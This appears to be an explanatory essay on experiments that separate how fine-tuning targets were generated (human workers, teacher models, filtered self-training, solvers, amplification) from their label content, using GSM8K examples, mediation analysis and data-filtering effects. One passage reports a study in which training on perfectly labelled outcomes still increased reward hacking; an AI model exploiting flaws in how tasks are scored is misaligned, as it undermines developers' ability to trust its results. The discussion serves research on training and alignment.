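# Experiments that separate how training targets were produced from what they say

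## What a target-generation procedure is and why its effect is disputed

A target-generation procedure is everything that produces the outputs a machine-learning model learns to imitate in training. People or a stronger model can write these outputs, a program can compute them, or the model in training can produce its own while a filter removes the bad ones. Developers usually choose a procedure based on cost and accuracy. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, expect that two models trained on equally correct answers could still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs because the answers were produced differently. Others expect the procedure to have no effect beyond what anyone could find by reading the training data. Experiments can test this, but changing the procedure tends to change the answers too, so the two effects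 must be separated carefully.

### Fine-tuning, loss and new inputs

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given an input $x$, such as a question, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole output $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Pretraining on a large body of text gives $\theta$ its first values. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts them on a smaller set of pairs, each made up of an input $x$ and a target $y$, the output the model should produce for it. The adjustment lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy:

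$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the target, given the input and the target's earlier tokens. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models with this loss on GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They then had each model write one solution to every unseen problem and checked the final number.

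The formula contains $x$, $y$ and $\theta$, but no term for who wrote $y$. It also constrains the model only on the training inputs. Many settings of $\theta$ fit the training set about equally well but produce different outputs on new inputs, so a low loss only partly determines how the model behaves on them.

Test inputs from the same source as the training inputs reveal little of that disagreement. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test draws its inputs from a different distribution. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network trained on forks with three to five tines, in every material and lighting, and then shown a fork with two or six. A network that learned to detect tines and a handle will recognize the new fork, but one that learned to check for three to five tines will not, even though both would score the same on ordinary forks.

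### Five answers to one question

In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6.

A human worker writes something like "four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen, 8 dozen make 96 cookies, and 96 shared among 16 people gives 6 each." Cobbe and colleagues asked their workers to explain as much as possible and let them write in their own way, so the solutions in GSM8K vary in style.

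A stronger model can write the target instead. This is called distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and the model being trained as the student. The student may copy the teacher's text or, in some versions, the probabilities the teacher gives to each token. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote everything in *TinyGSM* (2023), a set of word problems in the style of GSM8K with solutions in Python, so its target for Beth would be a few lines of code. Fine-tuning on that set raised the score of Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, from 44.6% to 68.2% on the GSM8K test. But the teacher wrote the questions as well as the solutions, so the result doesn't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other.

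The student can also supply its own targets. In *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a model writes out reasoning and an answer for each question, a filter keeps the attempts whose final answer is correct, and fine-tuning on those yields a better model for the next round. The filter checks only the final answer, so a student that wrongly adds Beth's 4 and 2 to get 6 still passes, and its faulty reasoning goes into the training set. Cobbe and colleagues met the same problem when they labelled sampled solutions by final answer. Repeated sampling gives several targets per question. In one example from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), the kept solutions all reach 10, some in two calculation steps and some in one. The methods' names don't reliably show where the samples come from. *Scaling Relationship* takes its samples from the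 models themselves and calls the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning, while *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes "rejection fine-tuning" with samples from a teacher such as GPT-4.

A solver is a program with the solution method built in. Given 4 × 2 × 12 ÷ 16, it prints 6, either alone or with the steps written out in a fixed template. The steps are all correct and follow the same structure in every solution. Zelikman and colleagues point out that templates work only when a general solution is already known or a reasonable rule of thumb can be hard-coded, which rules out most interesting problems.

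Finally, someone can assemble the answer from many smaller model calls. For example, a coordinator asks one copy of a model how many dozen cookies Beth baked, a second how many cookies are in 8 dozen, and a third what 96 divided by 16 is, then reports 6. The training pair may include the subquestions, or only Beth's problem and the answer, 6.

These five targets have the same label content if only the final answer counts, but their text has almost nothing in common, and the text matters a good deal. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to output the final answer with no intermediate steps, its test score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. That gap is not evidence about procedures, because human workers produced both sets of targets and the student trained without steps also had to answer without any working at test time. Zelikman and colleagues tested addition of numbers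 with up to five digits. Their student reached 89.5% after 16 rounds of learning from its own filtered working, against 76.3% for a baseline that learned from bare answers. This result is also hard to interpret, because the amount of data and the length of training also differed.

Reinforcement learning looks like a separate subject, because it replaces the target with a reward: the model samples outputs, a rule scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Zelikman and colleagues show how close it comes to filtered self-training. Let the reward be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and write $\hat r$ for the sampled reasoning and $\hat y$ for the sampled answer. The gradient of the expected reward $J$ is then

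$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

Wrong answers contribute zero to the gradient, so only the samples that pass the filter count, and they contribute the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. Their method approximates this by taking the model's most likely output at each step instead of a random sample, and by reusing each batch for several updates. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) accordingly sort training methods by whether the text comes from the current student (on-policy) or from elsewhere (off-policy), and argue that this often matters more than the algebraic form of the loss.

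### The amplification experiments

Much of the alignment interest in the question goes back to Iterated Amplification, a proposal for training models on tasks too hard for any person to do or judge (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*). An expert $H$, ideally a human, takes a question $Q$, poses subquestions, gets answers to them from copies of the current model $X$, and composes an answer $A$. $X$ then learns from the pairs $(Q, A)$ by ordinary supervised learning. At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ has no useful help and can answer only the easiest questions. Once $X$ learns to answer those, $H$ and the copies of $X$ can together answer slightly harder ones. As this repeats, the targets stay slightly beyond what $X$ can do alone. To reduce the expert's workload, a second model learns to imitate $H$'s decisions and generates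 the training pairs in $H$'s place.

The experiments used five toy problems, including finding shortest paths in a graph and evaluating chains of variable assignments. In the simplest to describe, the task is to find where element $x$ lands after many applications of a permutation $\sigma$, a rule that sends each of up to 64 elements to another. Finding $\sigma^{2k}(x)$ is split into two questions with half as many applications each, first $y = \sigma^k(x)$ and then $\sigma^k(y)$. A hand-coded algorithm stood in for the human. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the model directly on the correct answers, which amounts to training on a solver's output.

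Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, using about twice the computation per question. It called the decomposing algorithm between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. This is a good result for the paper's purpose, which was to show that a model can learn a task from its decomposition alone.

The experiment compares two target-generation procedures, but it doesn't test whether the decomposition shapes generalisation. The held-out questions covered the same range of problem sizes as the training questions, 8 to 64, so no student was tested on an unfamiliar size. The outcome measure was accuracy over the course of training. Where amplification succeeds, its answers are the correct ones, and two students that agree up to size 64 could differ at size 100 without any difference in the published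 curves. Early in training, the amplified answers are often wrong, so the two procedures also produce different labels. Each task had only one decomposition. A test of the decomposition's influence would need at least two that lead to the same answers, for instance halving the exponent in one arm and removing one application of $\sigma$ at a time in the other, and would then compare the students on longer problems.

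Christiano and colleagues wrote that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that the trained model may solve the task in a totally different way, perhaps with heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. They considered this an advantage because solving pieces independently can be inefficient, but they did not measure whether it happens.

This fits a little awkwardly with the safety case for the scheme. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's proposal, gives as one condition that distillation must produce a faster agent that behaves as the human overseer would have, without losing important aspects of what the overseer values. On familiar questions, a low loss largely meets this condition. On unfamiliar questions, the condition requires more than matching answers, and if the student has dropped the overseer's way of working,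 it is unclear what else would make it behave as the overseer would. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) later proposed testing whether learning to decompose high-school mathematics problems beats supervised learning, which is again a question about performance.

### Do only the data matter?

On one view, the procedure that generated the targets can affect the student only through the dataset, such as its wording, the steps it shows, or the choice of questions. The loss is computed from the training pairs, so identical pairs give identical gradients however they were produced. Gradient descent fits the targets in whatever way is easiest for the student's network, and that need not resemble how the generator produced them.

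People who expect a trained model to pick up the reasoning behind its data tend to see a target as a trace of the process that produced it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* takes a similar view, arguing that feedback on each step encourages a model to follow a process that humans approve, whereas feedback on outcomes may reward an unaligned process. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (the researcher Alex Turner), goes further, reporting that training on perfectly labelled outcomes can still increase reward hacking, the habit of exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Turner concluded in the comments that, if the result generalises, the trained model depends on which intermediate computations earn reward as well as on which outputs do.

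A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* separated two claims in that conclusion. The first, which the commenter thought clear, is that rewarding an answer reached through written reasoning makes the model write such reasoning more often. The second is that training strengthens the internal computation that produced the output. This is less certain, because the gradient favours the easiest way of producing those tokens, which could be a different computation. Another commenter guessed that most of the effect would vanish if the student were trained only on the answers, and the authors agreed that the experiment was worth running.

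The distinction narrows the dispute. Written reasoning in a target is data, so someone who holds that only the data matters can accept the claim about written reasoning without changing their view. They can also accept the hypothesis in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* that another model's outputs push a student into a reasoning style it handles badly. The strict data-only view is hard to deny but of little practical help, because two real procedures almost never produce the same tokens for the same inputs. It is still unclear which features of the data, or channels, let a procedure affect the student, and whether any effect remains once the content that people care about is the same.

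### Three ways to test it

An experimenter can match the label sets by having both procedures answer the same questions and keeping only the questions on which the labels agree at a stated level of detail. If the labels only have to agree on the final number, Beth's problem stays in and a problem the teacher got wrong drops out. This filtering skews the training set towards easy problems, where agreement is more common.

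Experimenters can also keep the questions and final answers fixed and vary only the steps shown. For a problem whose answer is 6, one student sees 8 dozen, then 96, then 6. Another sees 24 cookies per batch, then 96, then 6, and a third sees only the 6. If the students perform differently on out-of-distribution problems, the steps shown are the likely cause. This design does not test whether a procedure affects a student when it shows no steps.

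The remaining approach is to control coverage, meaning which inputs receive targets and in what proportions. A filter on the student's own samples removes every problem the student never solves, while a solver removes none. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this gap by giving the model the correct answer as a hint on the problems it had failed, letting it write reasoning towards that answer, and deleting the hint before training. Sampling many times per question also skews the dataset towards easy questions, because they yield more correct samples. A fair comparison of a filter with a solver therefore gives both students the same questions and the same number of targets per question.

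## What can still differ when the labels agree

Write a training run as a function with two arguments:

$$\theta = T(D, w)$$

Here $D$ is the complete training data, including every input, every token of every target and the prompt around them. Everything else that influences the result goes into $w$, including the initial parameters, the order of the examples, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the number of steps. The output $\theta$ is the trained model. If two target-generation procedures yield the same $D$, and the experimenter uses the same $w$, training produces the same $\theta$. The two students then agree on every input, including inputs unlike the training data, even if experts wrote one set of targets and a random generator produced the other by chance.

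*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes training in much the same way to predict how a model would change if some of its training data were missing. It treats training as a chain of updates, where each new state depends only on the previous state and the gradient from the current batch. If the starting state and the batches are fixed, every run therefore goes through the same states.

A procedure can therefore affect the student only by changing $D$ or $w$. Effects through $w$ are easy to overlook. For example, if a developer stops training when the loss levels off, and it levels off early on a solver's repetitive targets, the student trained on those targets gets fewer updates than one trained on human workers' targets. Any difference between the two students may come from the difference in updates.

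In practice $w$ is partly random, so the same data can produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore study how a dataset changes the distribution of outcomes over many training runs. They find training examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily moving its mean. The identical-data argument still holds for distributions, because identical data and the same distribution of $w$ give the same distribution of students. But two procedures with the same average failure rate could still differ, for instance if one produces uniformly mediocre students and the other produces a mixture of excellent and useless ones.

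Random differences between training runs can have large effects. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the initial parameters and the data order. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities, using questions whose four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on questions that mixed the two groups. Final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Changing only the order of the fine-tuning data mattered much less, except for models on the border between failing and generalising. If an experimenter starts the two arms of an experiment from different pretrained checkpoints, their results could therefore differ sevenfold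 even when the targets are identical word for word.

### Soft labels, weights and on-policy data

Some training methods seem to break the argument, because the student changes although its labels look the same.

A soft label gives a probability for each possible answer, so two teachers can both rank "cat" first, one at 0.9 and the other at 0.6. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) describes teachers trained to fit a finite set of input-label pairs perfectly. Students were trained on the teachers' soft labels for a fraction of those pairs and tested on the rest. They learned non-trivial information about the unseen pairs, which the teachers could only have memorised. A student trained on the class names alone would have had no access to this information. Because the probabilities enter the loss, they are part of $D$, and two datasets that share only the top-ranked answers are different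 datasets.

The same goes for anything else the loss compares the student with. Yang and Park took two models that generalised badly and trained them to match a better model's next-token probabilities, which left their later accuracy on mixed questions at about 0.07. When they trained the same two models to match the better model's internal activations, and kept that loss on during fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. The activations were training targets, although a file of questions and answers would not include them.

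Example weights also belong to $D$. If a developer counts confident answers twice, the text stays the same but the gradients change. Ilyas and Engstrom represent a whole dataset as a list of weights over a pool of examples, with zero for each example left out. Reinforcement learning can make some weights negative, so that an update lowers the probability of a bad output. This complicates comparisons with fine-tuning, because the two methods differ both in where the outputs come from and in whether they use negative examples. *RL's Razor* (2025) separates these differences by comparing four methods on a science question-answering task. The two methods that sampled from the current model matched the others on the task but kept the model's output distribution closer to the base model's. Negative examples did not explain this result, because the offline methods moved the distribution further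 both with and without them.

On-policy data are a more awkward case. The student's parameters determine the next batch, so $D$ depends on $\theta$ as well as the other way round:

$$D_t = G(\theta_{t-1}, u_t), \qquad \theta_t = U(\theta_{t-1}, D_t)$$

$G$ generates the batch using random draws $u_t$, and $U$ updates the model. If the experimenter logs every batch with its weights, the log is an ordinary dataset once the run ends. Replaying it from the same initial parameters, in the same order and with the same update rule, reproduces the same student. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a looser version of this replay, with supervised fine-tuning on outputs generated during a reinforcement-learning run. This also reduced forgetting (the loss of skills outside the trained task), although reinforcement learning itself was still the most effective.

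With a log, experimenters can also see how the text changed during training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) compares outputs that the current student regenerates at every step with outputs sampled once from the initial student. The regenerated outputs grew longer and used more words such as "wait" and "hmm", eventually exceeding the teacher in both length and use of these words, while the outputs sampled once did not. An experimenter who compares the two procedures is therefore also comparing longer targets with shorter ones.

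*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) reports the most striking apparent counterexample, but the networks it compares started from independent initial parameters, so $w$ differed. The study trained game-playing agents in pairs. Only the active agent played, but both learned from its experience, in identical batches and in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well. In one variant, the passive network also received the target values that the active network had computed, so both had the same sequence of targets, and it still failed in all but the easiest games.

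Ostrovski and colleagues removed that difference in a second experiment. They trained one agent partway, copied it, froze the original, and trained the copy on games played by the frozen original. The copy started with identical parameters and near-optimal play, but its performance decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games. This time $D$ had changed. An agent that plays for itself tries the actions it overrates and gets corrected. The frozen original rarely tried the actions the copy overrated, so the copy's errors could persist. Both results fit $\theta = T(D, w)$. They also suggest that no dataset is good or bad for every learner, at least for networks that learn the value of actions in games. Whether the same holds for language models would have to be tested separately.

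### Which labels count as the same

Since real procedures rarely agree on every token, experimenters compare targets at a lower level of detail. A coarsening map $c$ makes that level explicit by sending each target $y$ to its label content $c(y)$. Two label sets match relative to $c$ if, for every input $x$ in the shared set,

$$c(y_A(x)) = c(y_B(x))$$

where $y_A(x)$ and $y_B(x)$ are the targets from procedures A and B. For Beth's cookie problem, several maps are reasonable:

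| What $c$ keeps | Targets that count as the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | Identical texts | Nothing in the target |
| The calculations, in order | Prose or code that goes 8, 96, 6 | Wording and format |
| The final answer | Any solution that ends in 6 | Wording, format and steps |
| Whether the answer is correct | Any two correct answers, or any two wrong ones | All of these, and which wrong answer appears |

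The phrase "same labels, different procedure" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the map $c$. If $c$ keeps every token, and the inputs and $w$ also match, the procedure has no effect, and no experiment is needed to show this. If $c$ keeps only the final answer, the datasets may still differ in many ways, and the argument gives no prediction. People on opposite sides of the dispute can both be right if one is thinking of the top row and the other of the third.

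Epidemiologists have a similar problem when one name covers several versions of a treatment. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who stop within weeks and mothers who continue for months, with or without supplements. Each version may affect the infant's weight differently. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* calls these multiple versions of treatment and explains that they give a person more than one potential outcome under what looks like a single treatment. For a causal estimate to make sense, *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* requires only that the differences between versions not meaningfully change the effect.

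For training targets, the corresponding condition is that any two datasets with the same inputs and the same values of $c$ produce students that behave alike on the OOD test. Epidemiologists usually have to assume a condition like this, but an experiment on target generation can test it. If the condition fails, something that $c$ discards affects generalisation.

It matters that the experimenter picks $c$ before training, because afterwards one can always find some detail on which two datasets differ and claim that the labels never matched. The choice of outcome matters too. If A writes in French and B in English, their labels match relative to the final answer, but a test that counts French words will show a huge effect of procedure. Nobody disputes that students imitate visible features of their targets. An outcome that is not already visible in the discarded detail, such as accuracy on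 longer problems, is more informative.

### The channels

Since $c$ is applied to one target at a time, it also misses features of the dataset as a whole. The main channels through which a procedure can affect a student are these:

| Channel | How two datasets can differ | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected inputs | One procedure leaves hard questions without targets | Use the same questions, with the same number of targets for each |
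| Pattern of errors | Both sets are 10% wrong, one at random and one on every division problem | Match the wrong answers question by question |
| Traces | One solution goes through 8 dozen, another through 24 per batch, a third shows no steps | Give both sets the same steps |
| Wording | One generator writes terse code and another writes chatty prose | Rewrite both sets into one form |
| Variety of answers per input | A solver repeats one solution, while sampling gives several | Equalise the number of distinct solutions per question |
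| Prompt shown in training | The generator saw an instruction that one dataset keeps and the other omits | Train both students with the same prompt |
| Order | One set runs from easy to hard and the other is shuffled | Put the same questions in the same positions |
| Match between generator and student | The student already finds one set of targets probable and the other surprising | Train several different students on both sets |

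Order acts through $w$. The match between generator and student is a relation between $D$ and the student's initial parameters $\theta_0$, and one rough measure of it is the average log-probability that the untrained student gives to each token of the targets:

$$m(D, \theta_0) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$$

where $N$ is the total number of target tokens. A dataset has no single value of $m$, because a different student gives a different one.

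It is hard to change one channel without changing others. Rewriting code as prose changes the wording, but also the number of tokens and usually how well the targets match the student. If the student does the rewriting, that match may change more than anything else. When the two sets agree on every final answer, they no longer differ in their pattern of errors, but discarding the questions on which they disagreed changes the selection of questions.

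### Total effects and effects through one channel

A developer choosing between two procedures, A and B, mostly wants to know the total effect of the choice. The developer can measure this by training one student on whatever A produces and another on whatever B produces, letting every channel vary, and comparing the two students. To find out why the students differ, an experimenter has to intervene on the channels.

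Statisticians study this problem as mediation, where part of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable called the mediator. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the controlled direct effect as the effect of the cause while the mediator stays at a chosen value. With the generator as the cause and wording as the mediator, it is

$$\mathrm{CDE}(m) = \mathbb{E}[Y(A, m) - Y(B, m)]$$

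where $Y(A, m)$ is the OOD failure rate of a student trained on A's solutions in wording $m$. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats the cause and the mediator as two factors that the experimenter can manipulate, which gives a 2 × 2 design when each factor has two settings.

Measuring a channel without manipulating it can mislead, even when the experimenter assigns the main cause at random. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, explains why with a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy. Patients who received therapy had fewer depressive symptoms but also took more antidepressants. A simple regression on therapy and antidepressant use suggested that the antidepressants made depression worse, almost certainly because the patients in the most difficulty were the ones taking them. Similarly, if datasets with longer targets produce worse students, length may not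 be the cause, because generators tend to write more on hard questions.

Pearl points out that some direct effects would require testing the same patient both with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. Model training avoids this problem because an experimenter can train the same initial model as many times as the budget allows, with the same $w$ each time. The hard part is producing the data, since someone has to write A's solutions in B's wording without changing anything else.

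### A worked 2 × 2 example

Suppose generators A and B answer the same mathematics questions and agree on every final answer. (All the numbers here are invented.) The experimenter trains some students on the raw texts and others on canonicalised texts, which a rewriting model has put into one common form. The students then take a test of unfamiliar problems, with these failure rates:

| | Raw targets | Canonicalised targets | Reduction in points |
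|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 30% | 14% | 16 |
| Generator B | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Gap in points | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The total effect of using A instead of B is 20 points. Holding the wording in the common form leaves a controlled direct effect of 4 points. The other 16 points are 80% of the total, a share epidemiologists call the proportion eliminated. *Targeting continuity of care and polypharmacy to reduce drug–drug interaction* defines it as the part of an effect that would disappear if a policy fixed the mediator at a certain level.

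If the gap is not noise, canonicalising removes 16 of the 20 points. A developer who has A's data and wants fewer failures can use this result without knowing the mechanism. Attributing the 16 points to wording is a stronger claim, and it fails if wording interacts with the solutions or if the rewriting changed more than wording.

Interaction comes up because the raw column changes two things at once. It compares A's solutions in A's wording with B's solutions in B's wording, and no student has trained on a swapped combination. Suppose A's solutions in B's wording would give 14% failures. The four known rates still allow very different results for B's solutions in A's wording:

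- They might give 26% failures. A's wording then adds 16 points whichever generator supplied the solutions, and the 16 points belong to wording.
- They might give 10% failures. A's wording then does no harm to B's solutions. The damage needs A's solutions and A's wording together, perhaps because A skips steps and its terse style leaves no hint of what is missing.

In the 10% case, the credit depends on the order of the changes. If we start from B and swap in A's solutions and then A's wording, the failure rate goes from 10% to 14% to 30%, so wording is credited with 16 points. If we swap the wording first, the rate goes from 10% to 10% to 30%, so wording is credited with none of the increase. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) treats both orders as legitimate ways to split a total effect. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the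 formulas for VanderWeele's four-part version, which gives the interaction its own terms. In that version, the 16 points are a pure indirect effect if the missing rate, for B's solutions in A's wording, is 26%, and a mediated interaction if it is 10%.

This is why *Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (2020) notes that subtracting a controlled direct effect from a total effect generally gives the indirect effect only if cause and mediator do not interact. The obvious remedy is to train students on both swapped combinations. Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. If there is none in percentage points, there will generally be one in ratios. The comparison itself also looks different as a ratio, since A's students fail three times as often as B's on raw targets and 1.4 times as often on canonicalised ones. B's failure rate may have stayed at 10% because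 a tenth of the test problems are too hard for any student of that size.

Rewriting causes a separate problem, because a model asked to change only the wording may also correct an arithmetic slip in the middle of a solution or add a skipped step. The final answers still agree, so comparing them would not reveal the change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured how such side effects distort related experiments on reward models, which score the outputs of language models. To estimate how much the scores depend on an attribute such as positive sentiment, they had a language model rewrite each text to reverse the attribute and then rewrite it back. If only sentiment had changed, the second rewrite should have restored the original distribution of scores, but it did not. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always fixed typos, whichever way it was rewriting.

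Their remedy is to compare rewrites with rewrites of rewrites, so that both sides have had their typos fixed. This gives an unbiased estimate if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score without interacting with the attribute. The method is designed for scoring finished texts, and side effects may not cancel in the same way after training. Still, one could use a similar check in the 2 × 2 design by rewriting A's canonicalised targets back into A's original wording and training new students on them. If the failure rate returns to about 30%, wording is a good explanation, provided the rewriter did not also reintroduce omissions or faulty steps. If it stays near 14%, the first rewrite probably changed something else that mattered.

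The remaining 4 points also have several possible explanations: differences in the steps, traces of A's style that survived canonicalisation, or chance. They do not measure an effect of the procedure apart from the data, because the identical-data argument rules out any such effect.

### Standards for a comparison

Researchers can attribute an out-of-distribution difference to how the targets were produced, beyond their final answers, to the extent that the experiment meets seven standards. A study of one channel has to let that channel vary, so a study of wording does not have to meet the third standard.

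1. Both procedures answer the same inputs, and the students see those inputs under the same prompt.
2. The final answers agree question by question. Equal accuracy is too weak, because two generators can be wrong equally often on entirely different questions.
3. The targets have the same form, meaning similar length, format and wording. If rewriting achieved this, the experimenter checks that it left the solutions alone.
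4. Selection is the same in both arms. A question removed from one dataset also leaves the other, and each remaining question has as many targets in one as in the other.
5. The students start from the same model, and the experimenter tunes the optimiser settings for each arm over the same range and with the same number of trials. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) compares training on a student's own responses with training on fixed teacher responses, using the same 25,600 queries in the same order and the same optimiser settings. The student's own responses came out ahead by 69.8 to 68.6. The shared settings rule out a difference in learning rate, but they may suit one kind of target better than the other, and a gap of 1.2 points is small enough for that to matter.
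6. Each procedure generates several datasets, since one dataset can be unusual by luck.
7. The test is really out of distribution, and it plays no part in choosing the settings. Yang and Park's mixed-city questions meet the first half of this, because no fine-tuning question combined the two groups. Their median model scored 0.89 on new questions of the familiar kind, and most of the 278 models still failed to generalise to the mixed ones.

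## How a procedure changes which inputs get labels

Most procedures end with a filter. When the filter deletes the only target for a question, it removes the question too, which makes it hard to keep the same questions in both arms of an experiment.

In rejection sampling, a generator writes $K$ solutions to each question and a checker discards those with a wrong final answer. Suppose each attempt at question $x$ succeeds independently with probability $p(x)$. Then

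$$\Pr(x \text{ keeps a target}) = 1 - (1 - p(x))^K, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{number of targets for } x] = K\,p(x)$$

With four attempts, a question that the generator solves 90% of the time almost always stays in the dataset and contributes 3.6 targets on average. A question that it solves 5% of the time has a 19% chance of staying and contributes 0.2 targets on average. With 100 attempts, the hard question stays 99% of the time, but the easy one still contributes 18 times as many targets, the same ratio as with four attempts.

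Real pass rates vary about this much. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model almost always solved about 40% of the problems in a large dataset and almost never solved about 18%. In *LightReasoner* (2025), each model wrote one solution to every GSM8K training problem, and only the correct solutions were kept. This left between 4,000 and 7,000 of the roughly 7,500 problems, depending on the model. Repeating the process with the same teacher doesn't help much, because every cycle of generating and filtering leaves out the same hard scenarios, as *PROOF-Gen* (2026) notes.

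Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ outputs for each question and keeps the one with the highest score, so every question gets one target. If the developer adds a minimum score, questions whose outputs all fall below it drop out of the dataset. Choosing among outputs that have already passed a check changes only the target, and the question stays in the dataset. In one coding task from *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), four of 16 responses passed. A random choice among them picked a 6,945-token response that continued into unrelated code after the correct program, while a choice based on the teacher's own probabilities picked a clean 114-token response.

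A confidence threshold drops questions on which the model generating the labels gives inconsistent answers. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, sampled ten answers per question from a weak model, took the most frequent one as the label, and used its share of the ten as the confidence. Raising the threshold made the labels more accurate but lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. It also changed the mix of topics, with the share of questions on counting and probability falling from 10.79% to 4.31%.

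Deleting refusals removes questions by subject more than by difficulty. If a generator declines to discuss drug doses, the student gets no examples on doses. With a judge filter, another model decides which targets to keep, so its systematic errors also affect which questions remain. In *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter verifier compared each of five solutions per problem with a reference answer, and the final dataset kept only the matches. If a verifier like this misreads an unusual answer format, it can remove a problem that the teacher solved every time. Filtering out responses that exploit a flawed test, or number sequences in the wrong format, can also change which prompts remain.

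Some filters select prompts based on the student's own results. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes sampling at least four responses per prompt from the current student and keeping the prompts with at least two successes and two failures. This removes the prompts that are easiest and hardest for that student, so the filter would remove different prompts for a different student.

### Where STaR loses questions

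In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own correct attempts. In each round, a filter first drops every question the model got wrong. The model then retries those questions with the correct answer as a hint, a step called rationalisation, and any question it still gets wrong is left out of that round's training data. Fine-tuning starts again from the original pretrained model each time, and the new model goes back to the full list of questions.

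A question left out of the training set in one round can enter it in a later round if the model has improved enough to solve it. Without the hints used in rationalisation, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions. In the addition task, a model trained without rationalisation generally had to do well on sums of one length before it improved on the next, so longer sums entered its training set late.

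On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rationalisation raised the share of questions covered by the final training set from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, coverage rose only from 25.0% to 28.7% and accuracy from 10.1% to 10.7%. Only 0.5% of the GSM8K questions had hinted solutions, and the run with rationalisation had ten more rounds, so the hints may have contributed little to the small gain.

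The 3.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA may not come from better coverage alone. The restored questions also come with a different kind of target, because a model given the answer can reason backwards from it. In the paper's notation, ordinary attempts sample reasoning from $p(r \mid x)$, while rationalisation samples it from $p(r \mid x, y)$. *HEAL* (2026), which also uses known answers to repair failed solutions, warns that the repaired reasoning can be plausible but logically invalid.

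Zelikman and colleagues also tried to recover questions by sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the outputs more random. The resulting models did consistently worse than those trained without rationalisation, because more of the correct answers came with incorrect reasoning. In their one test on unfamiliar inputs, they added longer sums to the training set, and the student then solved many 9- and 10-digit sums, although it had never trained on sums of that length. They ran this experiment only with rationalisation, so we can't tell from it whether the restored questions were responsible.

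### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the questions but changes their weights

*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* first fine-tunes a pretrained model on the human solutions to GSM8K. The fine-tuned model then samples 100 solutions to each training question. A filter removes solutions with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation, and a second pass keeps one solution for each distinct list of equations. The original pretrained model then trains on the remaining solutions and the human ones.

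No question drops out, because each one keeps its human solution. A question the student never solves has only that target, while others may have six or more. The second pass limits this imbalance. A better generator can supply less variety. A LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters produced an average of 88.7 correct solutions per question, but only 2.78 with different equations, while a 7-billion-parameter model produced 53.3 correct solutions, 5.25 of them with different equations.

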